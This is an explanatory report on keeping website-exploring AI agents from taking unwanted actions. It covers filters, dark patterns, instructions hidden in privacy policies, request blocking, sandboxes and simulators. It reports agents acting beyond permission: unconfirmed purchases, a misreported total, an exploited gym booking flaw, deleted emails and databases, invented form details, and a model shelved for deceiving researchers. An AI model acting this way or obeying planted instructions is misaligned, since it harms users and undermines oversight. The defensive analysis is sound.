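A checking model may also help less as the agent improves, because the agent's remaining mistakes are the difficult ones. The developer site Tenten summarises an internal OpenAI test in which an automatic reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended behaviour during computer use from 22.0% to 4.3%, a reduction of about 80%. The newer GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 2.4% without the reviewer, already lower than Sol's with it, and the reviewer cut this to 1.8%, a reduction of 25%.

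A builder who wants to use two filters can run both on the same labelled risky actions and count how many both miss. Multiplying their separate miss rates will usually make the pair look safer than it is.

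## Failures that a more accurate filter would not prevent

An explorer could still place an order even if its filter correctly labeled every action that was accurately described to it. The browser may click on something other than what the filter approved. The description may leave out the saved card that turns a click into a purchase, or it may be wrong because a misleading page fooled the model that wrote it. The agent may also go ahead without permission.

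### Clicks that land on something else

Suppose the filter approves opening a kettle's product page. The agent outputs the coordinates of the kettle's photo, but before the browser clicks, a banner finishes loading and pushes everything down. The "Buy now" button for the product above moves to those coordinates, and the browser clicks it instead.

A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when something changes between checking it and acting on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes three versions in browser agents. The layout can change after the agent checks the page. A value can change while the button stays in place, so an agent with a $40 limit might check a price of $38 and buy at $45. Something the next step depends on, such as a one-time code, can also expire, so that the step no longer works even though the page looks the same.

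The paper focuses on attackers who cause or exploit these changes, but it notes that slow-loading content and third-party components routinely cause small ones, so an explorer would run into them on ordinary websites.

A click can also miss its target on a page that hasn't changed. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates, such as MolmoWeb, can hit the wrong button if it is off by just the gap between two buttons. Agents that pick elements by identifier avoid this error, but they can still pick the wrong element.

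The software around the model can also introduce errors. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source web-agent projects, which use a separate stage to turn a planned action, such as "open the product page", into specific browser operations. Most use fixed rules for this stage, but about 16% use a language model. If a filter checks only the plan, that second model can still choose the wrong button.

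The best remedy is to check again immediately before clicking. The software can look up which element is now at the chosen spot, compare its label and the price with what the filter approved, and restart the step if they differ. The gap between check and click is then a fraction of a second, instead of the seconds a language model needs. It can't be eliminated, because a shop's server may change a price after the page has loaded.

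### Harmless steps that add up to an order

In the example by Pahuja and colleagues, an agent shopping for a Wi-Fi router stops after clicking "Buy Now". That click was safe because the agent still had to complete a checkout. In an account with a saved card and one-click ordering, the same click could have bought the router. The page and the description of the action might be identical in both cases.

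Each step leading up to such a purchase can be reasonable. For example, a builder signs the explorer in so it can see members-only pages, using an account where someone on the team saved a card months ago for an unrelated test. The explorer then clicks a button that opened a form on every other site, but on this site the button places an order with the saved card.

An accurate filter can factor in the saved card if the builder gives it a summary of the account and the steps taken so far. The summary has to come from the builder because the card may appear only on a settings page that the explorer hasn't opened. It's simpler to use an account with no saved payment details.

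Deleting a customer's card may not prevent unwanted purchases, because a shop can hold the customer's money in other ways, such as a refund. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian news item, describes a shopper who wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one and paid for it with the refund, skipping the usual confirmation. The item is a second-hand account and doesn't identify the agent.

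Permissions can also combine to expose information. An agent called Grok Bot posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's workplace chat on Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA attributes it to a mix-up between chat names. A filter that judged each action separately might have approved both, because reading a bank statement for its owner and posting in the company's chat are ordinary jobs for an assistant.

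### Pages designed to mislead

A shop's form for checking whether a kettle is in stock might include a pre-ticked box that opens an account. The filter correctly approves the stock check, but the explorer creates an account by leaving the box ticked. A filter that judges actions has trouble catching this because the harm comes from an omission.

The box is an example of a dark pattern, an interface designed to steer people into choices they may not want. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested how often dark patterns work on web agents, using 600 tasks on websites generated for the study and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Some sites added items or fees without asking, and others made the user's preferred option hard to find or presented an optional account as compulsory. The agent could always avoid the trap and still finish the task.

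Six agents attempted each task ten times. On the generated sites, they fell for the dark pattern in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for people. On the copies of real sites, the range was 55.0% to 71.4%, compared with 33.4% for people. On versions of the generated sites without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so difficulty using the sites doesn't explain the failures.

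People also fell for hidden additions, the type of trick closest to the ticked box, 54.5% of the time. The best agent fell for them 50.0% of the time, and the other five agents ranged from 62.5% to 86.2%.

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and models that reason for longer are more susceptible to dark patterns, but their main comparison gives this little support. GPT-5 fell for them less often than the older GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5% on the generated sites), and the gap between the larger and smaller Gemini models was within the margin of error. The researchers also tried warning the agents in their prompts and adding a guardrail model, which is a kind of filter. Both helped only partly, and their effect varied with the type of dark pattern.

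*SusBench* (2025), a similar test with five agents and 29 people, found almost no difference between the two groups. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%. People did about as well as in DECEPTICON, but the agents did far better than the agents there. One possible reason is that Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each generated task and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to resist. But that can't explain why agents also fell for dark patterns so often on their copies of real sites. It seems safest to conclude that agents fall for dark patterns at least about as often as people do, roughly a third of the time.

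### Noticing a trick and going along with it

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at why agents fail. They built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and tested six agents on them. Four were general-purpose language models connected to a browser, and two were commercial computer-use agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

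The agents' written reasoning shows that some noticed the trick and went along with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 saw a ticked box that gave consent to share the user's information. One reasoned that because it was already ticked, "I don't need to interact with that one." On another site, which secretly added an item to the cart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. Of the people who did this task on their own, 70% avoided the trick.

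These agents had the information they needed, so a better description of the page might not have changed what they did. They seem to have treated anything outside the assigned task as irrelevant. The two commercial agents sometimes stopped to ask the user instead, which the researchers attribute to safety rules added by the agents' developers.

All six agents resisted claims that a product was popular, whereas the agents in DECEPTICON fell for such claims 60% to 94% of the time. Tang and colleagues tested each dark pattern on only one website, so the details of a single design could account for much of the difference.

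The study also tested whether human supervision helps. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, with the option of stopping it. The paper's text says that people did better as supervisors in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. The share who avoided an unnecessary account registration fell from 40.0% to 25.0%, though with only about 11 people per group, one or two participants could have caused that drop.

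Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. They also tended to look only at what the agent was doing and miss the rest of the page. It is easier to study people watching a recording than people supervising a live agent, but a recording may not show how closely they would watch an agent that was spending their money.

### Instructions hidden in fine print

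Agents read privacy policies more thoroughly than most people do, which also makes them vulnerable to instructions planted in the text. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) placed instructions to hand over personal information inside long policies that appeared during ordinary tasks. The tasks didn't require this information, but the surrounding text made the request look legitimate.

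The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airlines, health services and government offices. They altered the pages for each task in six ways, producing 234 test cases. Six agents attempted all of them, and 39 people attempted six each, using invented personal details. The prompt described every agent as "privacy-conscious".

The table gives the results for the hidden instructions and for another alteration, a paid membership that was switched on in advance.

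| | Fell for the fine print | Left the paid membership on | Completed the fine-print task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 18% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 97% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 100% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 95% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 100% | 74% |
| People | 90% | 77% or 36% | 100% |

Operator looks much safer than the others on fine print, but it completed only about half of those tasks. It may seem cautious partly because it did not always get far enough to do harm.

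The fine-print figures for people and agents aren't directly comparable, because an agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction, whereas a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering information the task didn't call for. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, probably because few people read such documents.

The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of people who left the paid membership on, 76.92% in a table and 35.90% in the text. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that people are more careful than agents about default settings depends on the lower figure. If the higher figure is correct, people did about as well as Operator.

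An explorer's filter can correctly approve "accept the privacy policy and continue", yet reading the policy can still change what the agent tries to do next. The filter can block that next step only if it checks every action, rather than approving the whole task at the start. AutoSurfer's ban on pop-ups would probably keep its explorer away from a policy in a pop-up window, but the same text can appear on an ordinary page.

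Newer results are better but still poor. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested open-source web agents against malicious requests from users, hidden instructions and deceptive pages. The attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time overall, and less often against commercial agents. The researchers counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete a harmless version of the same task, which avoids the problem with Operator's score.

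In tests, removing suspicious content before the model reads a page helped, as did making the agent tie each plan to the user's original goal. The second remedy suits an agent asked to buy one bouquet, since it can check that the order contains one bouquet and nothing else. An agent exploring every function of a site has no such request to check against. Its builders could instead give it a fixed rule, such as unticking every optional box before submitting a form.

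### Agents that act without permission

Agents sometimes take actions that their instructions forbid or that nobody requested. The documented cases involve agents that were working for users or being tested, so they are only indirect evidence about exploration. An exploring agent usually has no access to a user's inbox or credit card, but it may run thousands of times with nobody watching. News reports can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out the times an agent behaved properly.

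The best-known purchase began in February 2025, when the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, according to his account, which the NZ Herald republished. He logged in to grocery services so that it could search them, without considering that this also gave it access to his saved cards.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the amount listed in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. Operator reported a total of $19.68.

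OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The safeguard was weak because it relied on Operator itself to decide when to ask. Recognising the button as a purchase wouldn't have helped if Operator still didn't ask.

In an August 2026 case from Australia, Andrew, an employee of an AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a place in a popular gym class. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew hadn't asked it to do. If it sent the removal command directly to the gym's server, a filter that screened the buttons on a page would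 not have detected it.

*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes another agent, which opened accounts that its user didn't want. The software executive Christian Posta asked it to fix a problem on his computer. It did, but it also signed him up for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The source is an interview on a programmers' blog, so the evidence is weaker than for the eggs.

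Several agents have deleted things, though not while browsing websites. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes how a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, in nine seconds. When asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The quoted rule also covers only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it's unclear whether it applied to the database.

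In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* argues that the user expected an instruction to be a firm limit, but the agent treated it as "one signal among many". A model weighs a written instruction against everything else in its input, including the task it is trying to finish.

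An agent can also break a limit for a sensible reason. Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* describes an experiment in which Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, built a bookkeeping agent for a fictional company. The agent received two invoices from the same vendor for the same amount on the same day, decided they were duplicates and deleted one without asking. Harris thought the agent was right to be suspicious but wrong to delete the invoice.

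Clearer instructions may reduce these failures, but builders can't count on an agent to follow them. Another person quoted in the same article recommends designing the environment so that unexpected behaviour "has a limited blast radius" and people can detect and correct it quickly. This approach works better for a deleted invoice than for an order that a restaurant has already cooked.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, records what information each participant saw, which can help settle a dispute afterwards. But according to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

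### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also see this behaviour in tests before release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release it because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons for the cancellation. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond the scope of its assigned tasks, so trouble staying within a task was only part of the problem. Neither article describes tests of an explorer gathering training data.

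People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A model like that would be attractive for exploring websites because it would get stuck less often and reach more of each site. It would also be better at completing an order it wasn't supposed to place, so a builder choosing a model for an explorer should test whether it stays within its task as well as how many tasks it can finish.

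## Safeguards that do not rely on a model's judgement

Builders can also restrict what an explorer's browser contains, what it sends and which websites it can reach. These restrictions still apply when the model misreads a button or ignores its instructions. They have gaps too, but a person can often work out in advance where those gaps are, whereas a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

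### Withholding credentials and payment details

An explorer can't log in to an existing account without the password or pay by card without a card. The builder can withhold both with almost no effort by starting each run with a new browser profile, which has no cookies, saved passwords or stored cards, and leaving personal details out of the prompt. This prevents the one-click purchase described earlier, because the shop has no card on file to charge. It also prevents the explorer from logging out of an existing account or changing it, because the explorer isn't logged in to one.

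Many websites accept forms from anyone, though. An explorer without an account can still send a plumber an enquiry, sign a stranger up for a newsletter, vote in a poll, or book a table at a restaurant that doesn't ask for a deposit. It may be able to order a kettle from a shop that takes cash on delivery. It can also fill in a sign-up form with invented details, and some sites create the account before anyone confirms the email address.

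Agents sometimes invent details they lack. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders and applying for jobs, on live websites. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the charity Make-A-Wish a phone number that wasn't in the user's details. In another, an insurance site rejected the user's Toronto postcode, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York and carried on. Sites often accept made-up phone numbers and postcodes, unlike made-up card numbers.

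The main drawback of excluding logins is that the explorer never reaches the pages behind them, such as order histories and account settings. A test account with no saved card gives it access to those pages, but the explorer can then log itself out, change the account or post under the account's name.

### GET and POST

Each request a browser sends to a website has a method. Opening a page normally uses GET, and submitting a form that changes something normally uses POST. Rarer methods replace or delete things. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current web standard, published as RFC 9110, classes GET as "safe", meaning that it is "essentially read-only" and the sender neither asks for nor expects a change. The standard explains that this lets automated programs fetch pages "without fear of causing harm". Its examples of POST include sending the fields of a form and posting a message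 to a bulletin board.

A builder could therefore have the browser drop every request that doesn't use a safe method. The explorer might still click "Post comment", but the comment would not normally leave the browser. This would also stop most of the enquiries, newsletter sign-ups and restaurant bookings that an explorer can make without an account.

However, "safe" describes what the sender asks for, and the website may do something else. Fielding notes that clicking on an advertisement is a safe request even though it often charges the advertiser. Some sites log people out or delete things in response to a GET request. Under the standard, the owner of a page with an address like "page?do=delete" must disable the action for GET. Fielding warns of "unfortunate side effects" otherwise, because automated programs may fetch every link they find.

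### Google Web Accelerator

This seems to have happened in May 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator. The program sped up browsing by routing it through Google's computers, according to eWEEK's *Google App Speeds Up Web Surfing* (2005). It also fetched linked pages before the user clicked on the links.

Within days, customers of the software company 37signals reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were disappearing. The company blamed the accelerator, which it said was "essentially clicking every link on the page", including links for deleting things (Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005)). An "Are you sure?" message gave no protection, because a browser shows that message when a person clicks, and the accelerator requested the link's address directly. A crawler that collects addresses and fetches them later would also skip the message.

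Readers of the post described similar problems. One couldn't use web mail because the accelerator followed the sign-out link as soon as they signed in. Another said the accelerator had deleted sales leads from a company database. Others couldn't reproduce the deletions, and one suspected a fault in how Google stored copies of pages. The company's account is stronger evidence than the comments because its staff had investigated customers' reports, but the post includes no traffic records.

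Developers argued about who was at fault. The standard then in force, Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, stated only that GET "SHOULD NOT" be used for anything except retrieval. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) pointed out that this wording allows exceptions and argued that delete links behind a login were a reasonable one. He changed his mind after reading the comments, partly because a malicious page could trigger the same links from a visitor's logged-in browser.

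The standard's wording is stricter now, but that doesn't fix old websites. Bicking called unsafe GET links "as old as the web itself" and thought it unrealistic to expect people to fix them all, since many are in applications that hardly anyone maintains. A later version of the accelerator avoided some of them by skipping addresses that contain a question mark. An explorer could do the same, but it would miss many search results, because their addresses often contain one.

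According to the 37signals post, it's also hard to do damage this way on public pages. Delete links usually appear only to people who have logged in. Blocking by method therefore works best when the explorer also has no credentials. Such an explorer can still use up a site's capacity, distort its visitor statistics and cost advertisers money, but it has few ways to do lasting harm.

### Searches that look like submissions

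Blocking POST also breaks many harmless features. Reschke, Snell and Bishop explain in *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) that many websites send searches by POST because a complicated search may be too long to fit in an address, and addresses are more likely to end up in logs. Someone who doesn't know the site can't easily distinguish such a search from a request that places an order.

ClawBench's traffic gives an idea of how common this is. In 1,224 runs by eight models, the agents' browsers sent 177,687 requests using POST or another method that can change data on a server, not counting the requests that would have completed a task.

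| Purpose of the request | Share |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising | 57.1% |
| Security checks by content delivery networks, and reading data | 41.5% |
| Logging in and related steps | 0.7% |
| Updating the cart or session | 0.2% |
| Checking that a form is valid | 0.2% |
| Other requests containing words such as "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

Zhang and colleagues inspected the 464 requests in the last group and found that none completed anything irreversible. Only 111 runs contained requests that matched the final step of a task. A rule that treated every request of this type as risky would have raised about 1,600 false alarms for each of those runs, a precision of roughly 0.06%.

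More than half of these false alarms would do an explorer no harm, because they would block only trackers, which it can do without. Blocking the security checks could shut it out of a site, and blocking the requests that read data would leave some pages without their contents. Google's crawlers send POST requests, and restricting even the rarer methods can stop a page from displaying properly, according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*.

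A new HTTP method called QUERY may eventually help. It is safe like GET but can carry a long search like POST, so a builder could block POST and still let the explorer search sites that use QUERY. The standard came out in June 2026, and adoption will probably take years, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026).

### Blocking the request that commits a task

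Zhang and colleagues needed agents to go through real checkouts without buying anything, so they used request interception, which blocks a chosen request after the agent triggers it and before it reaches the website. They built it to test agents, but someone gathering training data could use the same technique.

A person first works through each task in the researchers' browser and identifies the request that would complete it, such as the one that places the order or sends the job application. A description of that request specifies a pattern for its address, its method and its required fields. When an agent later attempts the task, software checks the browser's outgoing requests against this description. If a request matches, the software saves a copy and blocks the request. All other traffic goes through, so the agent uses the real website until the last step.

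Suppose the task is to buy a kettle. The agent chooses one, enters an address and a card number, and clicks "Place order", but the software blocks the request, so the shop never receives the order. The software blocks any request that would place the order, even if the button is marked "Continue".

The agents also had a fake credit card, a disposable email address and personal details for an invented user. If the software missed a purchase, the payment would probably fail anyway.

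In all 153 human runs, the software blocked the intended request and never blocked ordinary navigation. By the same calculation as for InSTA's filter, a perfect score on 153 runs can't rule out a miss rate of about 2% at 95% confidence. The test was also easy, because the researchers had used these same runs to identify the requests. It shows that the software can recognise a request specified in advance, but an agent might take a route that the person didn't, such as an express checkout button that sends a different request.

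The agents' own runs provide less evidence, because most never reached the final request and the 111 that triggered the software covered only 35 of the 153 tasks.

### What interception lets through

In one task, Qwen 3.5 had to create a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle. It signed up for an account and then tried to create the poll. The software blocked the poll, as intended, but the new account already existed. This broke no rule, because Zhang and colleagues had allowed their agents to open accounts. A builder who wanted to exclude account creation would have to block the sign-up request as well.

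Agents also went to other websites. Some that had trouble with Uber Eats tried DoorDash, and one that was supposed to apply for a flat on Zillow turned to a contact message on viewit.ca, a Canadian rental site. The software checked for a particular request to Zillow, so it would probably have let a message to viewit.ca through. The paper doesn't say whether the agent sent it. A builder can prevent this by allowing the browser to open only the sites the task needs.

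The software can also intercept a request too early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products when the shop's checkout page automatically sent a draft of the order, with the address and phone number still blank. The draft matched the description of the final request. Zhang and colleagues present this run as an example of a model failing to finish a task. But their system ends a run when it intercepts a request, and the recording ends after less than three minutes, while the agent is typing the address. A false alarm may therefore have stopped an agent that was doing fine. If this happened during exploration, the builder would lose the rest of the recording.

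The researchers call their method a "task-scoped safety envelope" and don't claim it makes browsing safe in general. They left out tasks that involved several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or real payments they couldn't block safely.

Marking each task's final request also takes a lot of human work. The human runs lasted a median of 266 seconds. AutoSurfer can produce up to 1,000 tasks for one website, and at that pace a person would need about 74 hours to go through them once. Explorers look for tasks that have not been listed yet, so nobody can have marked the final requests in advance.

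A more practical version might mark requests for each site instead of each task. Someone could spend an hour on a shop's site, identify the requests for ordering, signing up and changing a password, and block them in every run. Since many shops use the same software, some descriptions of these requests might work on thousands of sites. This approach would still miss any action the person hadn't come across, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

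Interception also limits what the agent can learn. The recording stops at the click on "Place order", so it doesn't include a confirmation page, a declined card or a sold-out message.

### Sandboxes, generated sites and replicas

An agent can go past that click in a sandbox, because the operator controls the website as well as the browser. The operator can make a copied shop accept any card number and show a confirmation page, then restore the database. The agent can also practise changing a password or deleting an account, because restoring the database undoes both.

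Running the agent on a copy of a site in a sandbox protects outsiders even if the model misjudges what a button does, as long as the sandbox has no connection to the outside world. If the browser can also open live sites, the agent may leave the copy, as some agents left Uber Eats. A copied shop that can still send email might send an order confirmation to a real person.

An explorer can still spoil its own run in a sandbox, for example by logging out. Explorers working in parallel also need separate copies of the sandbox, or one may delete a product that another is trying to buy.

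Variety is harder to provide in a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues report that WebArena has 812 tasks on five self-hosted sites, while ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live ones. They also note that sandboxes leave out the instability and diversity of real websites. An agent trained only on copies might never encounter a bot check or a bank's request for a code to approve a payment.

Builders can get more variety by generating sites automatically. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) does this with finite state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A simple shop might have the states "kettle in cart", "address entered" and "order placed", with a rule that the "Place order" button works only after the agent has entered an address.

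The environment can then check directly whether the agent reached "order placed", without a model judging from screenshots. This avoids mistakes like those Explorer's judge made. *AutoWebWorld* also lets builders control how hard a site is by changing its state machine. They could presumably add a declined card or an expired session and have the agent encounter it as often as they liked. But a generated site contains only the behaviour its design includes, and real shops have many oddities that no designer would think of.

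Some companies make replicas of well-known shops and mail services for AI developers to train agents on. The sandboxes built for Fara-1.5 are in-house equivalents. A replica lets the agent practise on a layout it is likely to encounter again, including the buttons for paying and sending. However, replicas cost money and go out of date whenever the original changes.

### Learned simulators

WebWorld, the simulator that Xiao and colleagues built from a language model, draws each new page from a probability distribution,

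$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, h_t),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $h_t$ is the history of pages and actions so far, and $\theta$ stands for the simulator's weights. No request goes to a shop, so the agent can practise paying or closing an account without affecting anyone.

The researchers used the WebWorld simulator to produce 8,000 trajectories for training agents. They began with specific tasks, such as booking a flight to London on March 15, and had a language model make them vague, as in "Book a flight to somewhere on sometime". An agent pursued the vague goal in the simulator, which could invent any flights. The researchers then turned the trajectory into a specific task that matched those flights, had the agent attempt it, and kept only the successful runs.

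They fine-tuned two open models on this data and tested them on WebArena and on MiniWob++, a collection of short exercises on simple web pages.

| Model | WebArena before | WebArena after | MiniWob++ before | MiniWob++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 20.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.1% | 24.3% | 54.9% | 63.2% |

These gains are much larger than the margins of error, so practice in a simulator can improve an agent's performance on working websites. The gains varied by site, however. The smaller model improved by 18.3 percentage points on WebArena's forum but only 3.6 on its shopping sites, while the larger one improved by 14.7 and 8.6. The paper doesn't compare the simulated trajectories with the same number of real ones, so it doesn't show how much an agent loses by practising in a simulator instead of on real sites.

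Xiao and colleagues also measured how realistic the simulator's pages are. A language model scored whether each predicted page correctly reflected the effect of the action. The largest version of WebWorld averaged 71.0 out of 100, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 used as a simulator (71.3). In a second test, a judge saw a simulated page and the real one and picked the more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the simulated page would win about half the time. GPT-4o picked the page simulated by the smallest version of WebWorld 42.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 picked it 31.7% of the time.

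The simulator's mistakes can carry over from one page to the next, because it writes each page from a history that includes the earlier simulated pages. If it leaves a delivery charge out of the cart, the charge may also be missing at checkout.

The researchers also found that WebWorld tends to be too optimistic, producing the outcome the agent seems to be working towards. This is a particular problem for practising payments. A real shop may decline the card, reject the address or be out of stock, but an optimistic simulator may confirm the order even if the agent left a required field blank. An agent trained there could learn to fill in forms carelessly.

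WebWorld probably also has less data for simulating payments. Its crawlers had no saved cards, and some of its exploring agents had instructions not to pay, so its recordings of live sites are unlikely to include many completed purchases. The simulator would then have to base its confirmation pages largely on what the underlying language model had already learned about shopping. Builders could improve the simulation by adding recordings of sandbox purchases.

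Training a simulator also takes a lot of computing power. The largest version of WebWorld took nearly 13 days to train on 16 A100s, which are powerful AI chips. A simulator can't replace exploration of a particular website, because it might show a gift-wrapping option that the real shop doesn't have.

An agent can also use a simulator to preview its actions. Xiao and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at each step, predicted the result of each with WebWorld, and had another model choose the best. On MiniWob++, this raised the success rate from 64.3% to at most 67.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that simulators are more useful for producing training data. The same technique might catch a purchase on a live site before the agent clicks, but only if the simulator predicts the purchase, so it would be another model-based filter.

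## What exclusion costs the agent, and training it to stop and ask

People want agents to buy things, book tables and update accounts, but builders usually keep these actions out of exploration. An agent trained on filtered recordings gets plenty of practice at searching and comparing, but very little at handling what happens after it clicks "Place order". Awadallah and colleagues write that they built sandboxes for Fara-1.5 because an agent limited to the open web never observes "how purchases are confirmed, or how messages get sent".

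Excluding logins, payments and account changes from training leaves out many of the steps where things go wrong. Suppose an agent clicks "Place order" for a kettle and the page freezes. A careful person would look for a confirmation email before trying again, but an agent that has never seen a checkout stall may click again and order a second kettle.

### Leaving an action out doesn't make it impossible

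Builders usually start from a base model that has probably already learned from text and images how online checkouts work. Placing an order also takes the same typing and clicking as searching for a recipe. A model that has never practised a purchase may therefore still be able to make one.

Awadallah and colleagues designed Fara-7B's training data so that each recording stops before any action that needs the user's permission, including posting. In a later test on imitation websites, the model published a post without asking. The more likely explanation is that writing text and pressing a button are general skills, but a few posts may have slipped into the training data, because another model decided where each recording should stop.

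So exclusion is a poor safeguard for a finished agent, because it may leave a model that can place an order but has never practiced doing so carefully.

### Practising behind a login

Fara-1.5 gives some idea of how much the missing practice would help. Awadallah and colleagues tested it on new tasks in the six sandboxes that had supplied part of its training data. They compared it with Fara-7B, whose data came only from the open web, and with GPT-5.4, which had produced Fara-1.5's demonstrations.

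| Sandbox | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5 (9B) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16.4% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Calendar | 11.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Media streaming | 21.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Machine-learning experiments | 11.5% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Marketplace | 18.0% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| Scheduling | 34.3% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Average | 18.8% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

The improvement from 18.8% to 71.8% in the sandboxes has several causes. Fara-1.5 has a newer and larger base model, better demonstrations and more training data. It also improved on ordinary live websites, from 34.1% to 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web. Practice in the sandboxes probably helped too, because its score nearly quadrupled there but only nearly doubled on live websites. Some of that practice, however, would have taught it the layout of these particular sites.

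Fara-7B's training to stop before sending an email may also have lowered its score, because a task that requires sending one counts as a failure if the email never goes out. The 18.8% therefore reflects both tasks Fara-7B couldn't do and tasks it was trained not to finish.

In a second experiment, Awadallah and colleagues tested whether skills learned on replica sites carry over to live ones. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and generated demonstrations on them. A model fine-tuned on a small amount of data from unrelated sites completed 73.4% of tasks on the four live sites. A model fine-tuned on the same data plus the replica demonstrations completed 83.4%.

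This is good evidence that practising on a copy of a site helps an agent on the original, though the second model also had more data overall. The test tasks came from WebVoyager, a benchmark made up mostly of information-finding tasks, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that has practised paying in an imitation shop will pay correctly in a real one.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

ClawBench comes closer to measuring that. Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they used regularly and what they did there, and kept the tasks that involved submitting something, such as an order, a booking or a job application. Agents worked on the live sites, and the benchmark's software blocked the last request. A model then compared each run with a recording of a person doing the same task.

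| Model | Tasks completed, of 153 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% |

There were 68 tasks that no model completed, although a person had completed every one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the top score and was also the judge, but it does not appear to have inflated its own score, since human reviewers gave it a slightly higher one (34.6%).

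A lack of checkouts in the training data doesn't explain these scores very well. Sonnet completed about 10 of the 16 shopping tasks and 6 of the 8 social ones, but none of the 8 job-search tasks and only 2 of the 13 travel tasks. If missing payment data were the main problem, shopping should have been among its worst categories. The groups are small, though, and some companies may train on purchases in sandboxes.

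GPT-5.4's ClawBench score is even harder to explain by a lack of skill. It completed 83.4% of Online-Mind2Web and 79.4% of the tasks in the Fara-1.5 sandboxes, where many tasks involve changing something. In ClawBench, it ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. In at least half of its runs the browser sent no requests, so it never opened a website and can't have failed those tasks at the checkout.

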